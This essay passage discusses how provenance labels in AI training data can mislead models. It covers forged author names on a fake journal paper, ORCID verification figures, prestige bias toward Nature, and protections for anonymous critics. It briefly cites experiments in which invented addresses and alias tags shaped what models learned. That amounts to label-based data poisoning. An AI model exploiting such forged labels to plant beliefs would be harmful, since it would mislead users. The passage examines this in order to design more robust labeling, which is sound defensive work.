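An author's name is the easiest label to forge. Retraction Watch reports that a publication calling itself the Journal of Digital Health Implementation listed the cardiologist Eric Topol and researchers from other prestigious institutions as authors of a paper they had not written. The site went offline within hours after they discovered it, but a crawler that had already visited the site would have saved the paper with their names on it. Invented addresses also influenced the models in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so a convincing fake could influence a model that had learned to trust labels.

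A confirmed ORCID number is harder to fake than a name, but a developer can't treat every unconfirmed name as a forgery. Of the 9.8 million authors in Crossref's ORCID figures, 6.0 million had given permission for automatic updates to their records, and 3.7 million had not responded.

A genuine label can also mislead a model if it teaches the model to favor prestigious sources. Nature published the birdsong study and featured it in a podcast and a commentary, but never published the critics' comment. A model that had learned to give Nature more weight would have been more likely to accept the study than the criticism. Nature's papers may well be more reliable than average, but in this case the label would have favored the wrong side. The alias experiments showed the same risk, since a usually reliable tag led models to learn the occasional mistakes it was attached to.

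A label that describes how a criticism was checked would be less prone to this problem. Readers learn more about the complaint from "A statistician recalculated the table" than from the name of the journal or the critic's university. A chatbot's correct complaint about the eleven patients could also get the same label as a professor's.

Records that depend on names disadvantage critics who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Lausanne, published a blog post in 2023 about problems with the proceedings of several computing conferences. The chair of most of those conferences sued him, and in 2025 a court convicted Pirelli of defamation. Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs* reports that an appeals court later overturned the conviction and ordered the plaintiff to pay his legal expenses. A junior researcher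 who watched the case might still decide to stay anonymous or say nothing.

If a developer gave anonymous criticism less weight, a model would learn less from these people. Crossref already lets publishers register a reviewer as anonymous. A journal could go further by privately confirming a critic's identity and recording only that it had done so and what someone checked. A permanent pseudonym would also let readers see whether the same critic had been right before, though a long series of criticisms on related topics can reveal who wrote them.
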